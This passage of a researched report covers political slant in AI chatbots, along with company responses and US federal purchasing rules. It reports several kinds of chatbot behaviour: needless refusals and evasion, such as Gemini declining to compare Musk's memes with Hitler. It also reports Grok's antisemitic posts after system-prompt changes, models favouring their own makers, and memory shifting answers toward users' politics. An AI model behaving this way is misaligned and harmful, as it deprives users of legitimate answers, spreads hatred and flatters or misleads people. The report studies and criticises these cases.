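Suppose a refusal gets 0.50 from both sides and a careful two-sided answer gets 0.70 and 0.68. The refusal has no gap between its scores, but both sides prefer the other answer, so the first step eliminates the refusal.

To apply the definition, the researchers chose 20 issues that turn mostly on values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered in their default style. GPT also wrote one version for each side and a "balanced" version with a paragraph for each. 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four issues, then rated one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. Each participant gave seven ratings per answer, for a total of 208,152, which the researchers released as the PARETO dataset. The table shows average approval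 across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals approved of the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but the gaps were small compared with those for deliberately one-sided answers. For GPT, the gap was 0.12 for default answers and 0.28 for answers it wrote for liberals.

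Grok had almost no average gap because liberals liked its answers less. Conservatives liked them no better than GPT's and less than Claude's. Its answers were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. The small average gap also combines opposite leanings, since Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. In Hall's rerun of the slant survey in late summer 2025, Grok had been the most left-slanted model. xAI may have changed the model in between, but the two studies also used different questions and ratings, so the whole shift cannot be attributed to the company.

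The balanced answers came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of issues, and on average people's approval of them was less than 10% lower than for answers written for their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. These people objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

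### What a default score misses

All these tests rate the answers a model gives when it has no information about the user. Many people now ask ChatGPT about politics in accounts whose memory feature stores information about them. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment by Princeton researchers with 160 users in five states, in the last days before the November midterms. ChatGPT answered the same questions in each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats let the researchers subtract differences due to chance.

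With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is very small, the results are preliminary, and the ratings came from two AI judges, which have the weakness already described. But a Democrat and a Republican who ask ChatGPT the same question may get slightly different slants, and an audit that uses a fresh account would miss this. Outright advice was rare, with two endorsements in 576 answers about how to vote.

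OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, which models need to find current candidates and polls because their training ends well before an election. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, found that Grok often read the New York Times when asked about Senate races, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. In Convovo's test, by contrast, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the slant in that test to the models' choice of sources and topics.

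What counts as left also depends on the country, so a model that is left of centre in the United States may be in the centre in Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 Swedish political issues. Researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties in the 2026 election. Most of the models were near the middle and favoured no single party, but Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

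### Where the slant comes from

A left lean could come from much the same sources as the hiring preferences: the training text, the raters and the rest of post-training. Because most companies' models lean the same way, the text they share is again an obvious candidate. But the early polling research points to post-training. In the OpinionQA work, models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of less educated, poorer or more conservative people, while models refined with human feedback tended towards those of more liberal, better educated and richer people.

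Later comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions generally show that post-training increases the liberal lean, but they don't establish which part of post-training is responsible. The people rating responses may be more liberal than the public, or may follow instructions that favour one side. They may also reward a tone, such as caution and sympathy, that accompanies liberal positions in the training text. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that bias in feedback data is often unintentional, though developers sometimes introduce it on purpose.

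Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on data about truthfulness, with no instruction to favour any politics, and the models still leaned left. Reward models score possible answers during post-training so that the chatbot learns to prefer the high-scoring ones. A developer can therefore produce a left-leaning reward model while aiming only at truth. The result does not establish that the left is right more often, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model that has already absorbed a great deal of political text, and the slant may have come from there. Many political statements, such as that a tax should rise, are also not true or false in the way that a date is.

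If training for truthfulness alone can give a model a political lean, a lean does not prove that anybody trained the model to protect women or minorities. The pattern across issues is also hard to explain if fairness work is the main cause. Respondents saw a left slant on the death penalty, which has little to do with how a system treats groups of users. In PARETO, most of the default answers on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech pleased conservatives more than liberals, although one would expect anti-discrimination training to push models towards restriction.

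Some evidence also supports the critics. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, which companies offer only as a service, scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open models, which anyone can download. Rules about offence and stereotypes would have most effect on cultural questions. But closed and open models differ in many other ways, including their size, their raters and the companies behind them. Fairness work may well contribute to slant on questions of race and gender, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lean, and none of these studies has measured how much it contributes.

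### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be fully neutral, because even a moderate position is a political view. Declining to answer is not neutral either, since silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a sincere attempt at neutrality is hard to verify, because nobody can see a developer's intentions or predict all the effects of an answer. Fisher and colleagues add that, in practice, the people who write the training text and rate the answers have opinions, and a model whose answers are balanced on average can still produce a slanted one by chance.

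Some answers can still be less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing or setting out every reasonable view. Others apply to a whole system. Under "uniform neutrality" a chatbot gives everybody the same answer, while under "reflective neutrality" it mirrors each user's politics. ChatGPT's memory moves it slightly towards reflective neutrality, which gives users more of what they want but may also keep opposing views from them. The last approach is to accept that each model has a slant and to have many different models for users to choose from.

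Defenders of neutrality have several replies. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a less demanding version, in which a developer could justify a chatbot's rules without claiming that one way of life is better than another, provided that people accept some basic values such as tolerance. Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree with each other, and that trust can be measured without locating a neutral point. The difficulty then is deciding which sides to include. They suggest including a position when enough people hold it, however weak the arguments for it.

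Giving two sides equal weight may also preserve an existing injustice between them. Stray and colleagues reply that people usually disagree about which side is more powerful, and that equal weight gives a small minority more influence than its numbers would. This is a reasonable defence of equal weight for a general-purpose chatbot, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the minority is right.

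Chatbots can be too balanced, even on questions of value. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. In February 2024, Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and left the answer to the user. Hall cites that case as a warning against neutrality at all costs.

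### When balance and accuracy conflict

A chatbot that gave one paragraph to each side of the question "Is climate change caused by human activity?" would be balanced but misleading, because human activity is the main cause of recent warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, called the human influence "unequivocal" in 2021.

Each method of measuring slant has trouble with accurate answers to politically disputed factual questions, such as whether humans are responsible for climate change. In a survey of perceived slant, people who doubt the science may rate the accurate answer as left-wing. In a paired test, one prompt would ask for the case that humans are responsible and the other for the case that they are not. A truthful model cannot offer equally strong evidence for both, so a grader that compares strength of evidence would mark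 it down. OpenAI's rules penalise one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the score depends on whether GPT-5 treats doubt about the cause as legitimate. PARETO avoids the problem by using questions about values. Its creators expect balanced approval to favour the truth on factual questions too, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this.

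Most political questions about the climate go beyond the cause of warming. A user may really want to know whether the government should tax carbon. A good answer can state the cause without a rebuttal, then give the case for a carbon tax and the case against it, including the cost to people who drive long distances to work. Respondents could fairly judge the discussion of the tax for slant, but the statement about the cause should be judged on whether it is true.

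## How companies changed their models in answer to the charge

A developer has two main ways to change how its chatbot handles questions like the carbon tax. It can edit the system prompt, which is quick and affects every conversation at once, or change the post-training, which takes longer and alters the model itself. Musk's xAI made its best-known changes through the system prompt, and several of them went badly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rules on political neutrality and trained their models to follow them. Meta announced that it had made its Llama 4 models more balanced but explained little about how.

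### Grok's first incidents

xAI launched Grok in November 2023. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, writes that Musk saw it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. xAI has also called its goal a "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" system. These aims can conflict, because a chatbot built to counterbalance left-leaning rivals will not necessarily be neutral or accurate.

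xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, so in February 2025 users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation could see that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Trump. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee for changing the prompt without asking anyone. He said that Musk had no part in it, and xAI removed the instruction. The instruction had protected two people from criticism, which has little to do with correcting a political slant.

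On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on Musk's social network X. When one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok's reply discussed attacks on white farmers without mentioning baseball. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" but added that South African courts and officials had rejected it. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers.

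xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company admitted that someone had got around its review process for such changes, and promised further checks (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

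*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompt for replies on X included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In the same month, Grok had written that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence". The similar wording suggests, but does not prove, that a general instruction to distrust authority led Grok to question the death toll of one of the best-documented events in history.

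### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had written that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies Czopek examined included the false claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

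On July 6, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes two of them. Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

Two days later, Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X. A provocateur using the name Cindy Steinberg had called the children killed by a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok commented that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily took the chatbot on X offline.

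Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI explained more fully that a software update had restored old instructions for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which involve removing one part of a system to see whether the fault disappears. The company blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

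If this account is right, the fault came from combining permission to offend with an order to match the tone of the conversation, so in an antisemitic thread, Grok would be antisemitic too. The July 6 line about well-substantiated claims is not among the three instructions blamed. xAI removed that line from the prompt for Grok 3, the model behind the posts, but a similar one remained in the prompt for the newer Grok 4, and on July 15 the company restored it to the public chatbot. The line may therefore have been fairly harmless on its own.

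Outsiders cannot easily check xAI's explanation, because the company published its prompts but little about its training data or methods. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* called the explanation a "flimsy excuse" and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model.

The Decoder found that Grok 4, released on July 9, searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Its prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to Willison, xAI explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" that did not draw on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

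### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData (2025)). After the antisemitic posts, xAI's first fix had pushed the answers sharply left, and the company reversed it within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

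The Times also tested a business version that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The public chatbot's rightward shift therefore came largely from the prompts, and the underlying model was not very different from its rivals. xAI could push the model away from what it had learned in training, but the size and sometimes the direction of the shift varied by subject.

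Some of the changes had nothing to do with accuracy. Grok's original answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WUSF (2025)). Both answers are opinions rather than checkable facts.

Claims about political violence are easier to check against evidence. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, it answered that data associated the left with more incidents. Several studies support its June statement that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. The June and July statements could both be true, since one concerns deaths and the other the number of incidents. But the difference between the two tests was the instructions, and new instructions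 are a poor reason for a "truth-seeking" system to reach a new conclusion.

Grok did not lean consistently in one political direction in later tests. It was the most left-slanted model in Hall's 2025 rerun of the slant survey but strongly favoured Republican candidates in Convovo's test a year later.

### Correcting against an ideology

Google and xAI both overcorrected while trying to fix opposite faults. Google's rule that Gemini should vary the people in its pictures made no exception for historical figures, and xAI's instruction not to fear offending the politically correct made none for hatred of Jews. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

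An instruction to oppose an ideology is particularly risky because it gives the model a direction but no limit. "Less politically correct" describes both a blunt but accurate statement about crime rates and praise for Hitler. A rule about method has a clearer limit because a reader can check whether an answer follows it. In its revised prompt, for example, xAI told Grok to search for sources that represent all sides and to back politically incorrect claims with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

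Musk had been one of the first critics of "woke AI" and had made his main changes to Grok before Trump's order of July 23, 2025, so the federal government did not need to pressure xAI into making them. Some of Grok's users also wanted these changes. The repairs after Grok's posts about white genocide and Hitler were different because any developer would have had to make them, whatever its politics.

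### Meta, Llama 4 and Robby Starbuck

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to understand and explain both sides of a contentious issue. By Meta's own figures, Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at about the same rate as Grok.

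Meta's explanation is incomplete at best, since post-training usually makes models lean more liberal. Fewer refusals also do not guarantee equal treatment, and Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's paired test later that year.

Users had reason to want fewer refusals in any political climate. Meta's choice of Grok as a yardstick looks more like a signal to conservatives, since Musk had promoted Grok as the alternative to "woke" models. Meta made the statement after Trump took office but nearly four months before the federal order, so it cannot have been responding to the order itself.

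Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against companies' DEI policies, sued Meta for defamation the same month because its chatbot had generated false claims that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August, about two weeks after Trump's order, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI.

Meta had to correct the statement about Starbuck because it was false and damaging, and a left-wing activist would have had the same complaint. But correcting it did not require making him an adviser. Preventing false claims about named people mainly requires better sources and checks, and the balance of answers on abortion or taxes is a separate problem. The appointment is therefore among the clearest signs of conservative pressure on a company's AI work, although it came through a private lawsuit. It does not show that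 Starbuck changed how the models behave.

### OpenAI's rule of objectivity

OpenAI adopted its main rule on neutrality more than a year before the federal order. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the defaults in the first version, from May 2024, included "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and an instruction to encourage fairness and kindness. That version appeared three months after the scandal over Gemini's pictures, so public criticism may have influenced it, but Trump's administration could not have.

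In February 2025, the month after Trump returned to office, OpenAI added a commitment to "intellectual freedom" to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the main views without choosing one, but it should still state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Refusing to discuss a polarising topic counts as "a form of agenda".

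Some of the Spec's worked examples closely resemble the critics' complaints. In one, a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, and the correct reply is "Yes". Sibarium's 2023 question about a racial slur and a nuclear bomb had the same structure. In another example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the answer turns to the country's failings and marginalised communities. The Spec also requires the model to argue for almost any side on request, which would rule out the uneven refusals that Hochman found in 2023.

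These examples suggest OpenAI took the criticism seriously. They also describe faults that many users would dislike regardless of party, such as lecturing someone who asked a simple question about a holiday. In a public consultation, participants agreed with a model's rankings based on the Spec about 80% of the time, and OpenAI found especially high agreement with its principles on fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. People who like objectivity in principle may still disagree about what it requires in a particular answer.

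Users and developers can override the default, but only explicitly. A company building a product on OpenAI's models can instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model should then argue that position without telling the customer about the instruction. OpenAI accepts this as part of giving developers wide latitude, though it sets limits on deception.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and removed most of the guidance on style. It kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model can take a side if asked, but should not assume a user wants it to just because of what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, if ChatGPT's memory shows that a user volunteers for a Republican campaign, and that user asks whether the rich should pay more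 tax, the answer should be as balanced as it would be for anyone else.

The models do not always do this, as the Princeton experiment on ChatGPT's memory suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In the company's own tests, compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI), but those tests cover all of it, including tone and honesty.

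Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He regrets that OpenAI dropped passages on kindness and loving humanity, which he thinks were never just matters of style. The rule on objectivity has changed little since 2024, so the federal order is a weak explanation for it. The order may have had more effect on what OpenAI chose to measure and publicise. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* suggests that the timing of the company's bias study, less than three months after the order, "may not be coincidental".

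### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The 2026 version states that Claude should by default be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach" and that people across the political spectrum should rightly see it as fair. Anthropic pursues this through training and Claude's system prompt.

Politics may explain when Anthropic published its test of even-handedness, but it is harder to say what made its models even-handed. When Dunivin and colleagues interviewed versions of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, the models at first resisted considering social identity and stressed that they should "treat each person as a unique individual", which is what many critics of "woke AI" ask for. A company selling to people of all parties also has a commercial reason to avoid appearing partisan.

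Google promised new product guidelines after the Gemini scandal, but it has said less than OpenAI about related risks. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for statements by AI companies on manipulation and on conflicts between a company's interests and its users', and found none from Google about Gemini.

Their experiment suggests that written commitments are a poor guide to behaviour. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourable each reply was. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker than they treated the other companies. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and condemns everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models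 also favoured their makers, but the experiment found no such evidence for Google's, Meta's or Alibaba's.

In one reply about a blog post on Grok's habit of consulting Musk's opinions, Grok 4.3 recommended "No changes needed" in the user's dealings with xAI and praised the company's transparency. The experiment does not show whether xAI intended this, and it concerns loyalty to a company rather than to a political party. But OpenAI's models still showed the pattern even though OpenAI's Spec forbids steering users by selective emphasis.

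### Capitulation or overdue correction

Some critics regard the changes as surrender to the right. After the Llama 4 announcement, GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that presenting both sides can make discredited ideas look as credible as established research. Dunivin and colleagues argue more generally against neutral defaults. They write that a model that ignores race or sex can "launder subordination as neutrality" by treating the results of past disadvantage as ordinary differences between individuals. They want models to decide openly when identity matters and to invite users to correct them.

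Those who call the changes overdue can cite Hochman's paired requests and the survey in which respondents of both parties saw a left slant in most companies' models. On this view, the companies were fixing a defect that customers had noticed, and political pressure only made them admit it.

The second argument is persuasive when applied to uneven refusals, unrequested lectures and opinions presented as fact. Users of any party can want those removed, and OpenAI began writing rules against them before the government demanded neutrality. GLAAD's objection applies when a company seeks balance on questions of fact as well as values. OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent this by giving more weight to better-supported views. Meta promised to explain both sides of contentious issues but did not specify which issues have two legitimate sides.

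The changes to Grok are hard to describe as either a concession or a correction. Musk was not giving in to anyone, and replacing a chatbot's opinion with its owner's does not correct it. The Hitler posts also weakened the conservatives' argument, because a model instructed to resist political correctness had produced statements more plainly false and more hateful than the refusals and lectures they had complained about in 2023.

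## Federal purchasing rules against "woke AI"

OpenAI wrote its rule on objectivity and Musk began changing Grok before the federal government had a policy on political slant in AI. The government adopted one on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order restricts only what federal agencies may buy, so companies can still sell any LLM to other customers.

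Two other bodies had to turn the order into working rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, wrote instructions for agencies in December 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, spent much of 2026 drafting a contract clause.

### What the order means by DEI

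The order describes DEI as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's output. It defines DEI in AI as including the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, manipulation of how races or sexes are represented in a model's output, and discrimination by race or sex. The definition also covers "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

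The order lists very different faults. Almost everyone objects to false statements and discrimination, and researchers can test for both. But the order also lists the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias, which a model can hardly avoid when they appear throughout its training text. It does not distinguish between explaining a concept and endorsing it, though a personnel officer might reasonably ask an agency's chatbot what unconscious bias means. The list has limited legal force because it appears only in the order's statement of purpose. The order's definitions section covers "agency", "LLM" and "national security system", but not DEI, ideology or partisanship.

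The order gives three examples without naming any company. In the first, clearly a reference to Gemini, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. In the second, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. The third is a model's response that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

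The order's examples fit the rules poorly. Two concern pictures, but the order applies to LLMs, which it defines as models that produce "natural-language responses". The answer about misgendering is a moral judgement, so a requirement to be truthful would not clearly exclude it.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly credited Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke" for the order. Rufo, who had taken up the subject of ChatGPT's politics in early 2023, said he had helped identify DEI ideology in the written rules companies give their models. The order's list of concepts includes critical race theory and gender identity, both targets of Rufo's earlier campaigns in schools.

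### Two principles and a penalty

Agencies may buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Few developers would object to this aim, though every LLM sometimes falls short of it.

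The other principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" matters because much of the measured political slant in chatbots may be unintended. For example, reward models trained only on data about truthfulness still leaned left. The developer of a left-leaning chatbot could argue that it had not intentionally encoded any judgment. An official could reply that the chatbot was still not a neutral tool, and the order does not settle who would be right.

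The exception for judgments that users can find out about is also generous. A company could instruct its model to defend free trade and comply with the ban on hidden judgments by publishing the instruction. Publishing an instruction to defend affirmative action might not be enough, because the sentence that singles out DEI does not include the exception.

The order required OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents. OMB also had to account for technical limitations, give vendors some latitude and, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

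Each new contract must require the model to comply with both principles. If a vendor doesn't comply and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the decommissioning costs. The order doesn't define these costs, but they would presumably include removing the model from the agency's systems and moving its data elsewhere.

### OMB's instructions to agencies

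OMB's director issued the instructions, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Under the memo, models must not favour "ideological dogmas" of any kind. Vought gives no reason for the change, and a memo cannot amend an executive order, but an official who works from the memo has a rule that applies equally to dogmas of the left and the right.

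The memo covers every LLM an agency buys, whatever its intended use. Since December 11, 2025, agencies have had to include terms on the principles in any request for bids. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. By March 11, 2026, each agency had to update its purchasing procedures and give its staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires two years after it was issued unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

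National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where feasible. Agencies can also use models released under free open-source licences without the contract terms, but should first check them against the principles. The memo does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administrative work.

An agency must request four things from every vendor:

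- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles.

Major developers already publish most of this. The required model card comes from fairness research. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, partly to get companies to report how well a model works for different groups.

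An agency can request more information if the planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that this may be necessary for public chatbots. The agency can ask about system prompts, content filters, training that affects accuracy, work done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the federal one, which would include US states. It can also ask for bias test results and details of any controls a reseller has added.

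The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. But it sets no passing score. Contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, would have no rule for deciding whether a model was neutral enough, even Llama 4, which came last on Anthropic's test.

Some of the extra documents describe ordinary fairness work. An agency can ask how a vendor uses red-teaming to prevent biased output, and the memo notes that an agency will sometimes need to compare a model's performance in several languages. Under the memo, such tests can help a vendor win a contract, though a vendor that read only the order's attack on DEI might conclude that it should stop them.

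Finally, agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This helps an agency end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A vendor that invented its bias scores could therefore owe damages as well as lose the contract, but an honest vendor would not have made a knowingly false claim just because its model gave a slanted answer.

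### The contract clause from March to October 2026

GSA released its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026. The draft was stricter than OMB's memo. It covered AI systems generally, made contractors responsible for other companies' models, and restored the reference to DEI, this time spelled out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

GSA's draft also dropped the order's exception for judgments that users request or can find out about. If an agency's press officer asks for a speech in favour of a new tariff, a useful model will write a one-sided speech, which the order allows because the user asked for it. Read literally, the draft could have made it a violation for a vendor to train its model to do this.

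Under the same draft, the government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and did not have to disclose them. Keeping test questions secret is reasonable because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. But vendors also need to know the standard they have to meet. GSA could have published its definition of ideological content and kept only the questions secret.

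Another provision let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. The provision had little to do with political slant. The Pentagon had made a similar demand of Anthropic in February.

Industry objected, and GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA then published a much narrower draft on June 17. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell, reports that it applied only to LLMs that process government data, and dropped the reference to DEI and the licence for any lawful purpose. The draft still required contractors to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, but the government would have to give written notice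 of a violation, explain its basis, and let the contractor fix the problem before ending the contract and charging it for decommissioning. Contractors would not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets.

Businesses and civil-liberties groups still disliked the principles. CGP (2026), a coalition of federal contractors, pointed out that most contractors use other companies' models or build products on them, so they cannot "guarantee model neutrality". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in urging GSA to remove the requirements, which they called ill-defined. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, as Will reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

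GSA issued its current version at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its LLM prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

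| Text | Names DEI | Bans built-in partisan judgments | Decommissioning costs for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, with an exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find out about | After a reasonable time to correct the problem |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | No | Yes, with the same exception | Leaves the order's rule in place |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no exception | No limit and no set time to correct the problem |
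| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | Capped, and only after written notice |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No | No | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to include it from November 6 in an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies across the government use. The clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

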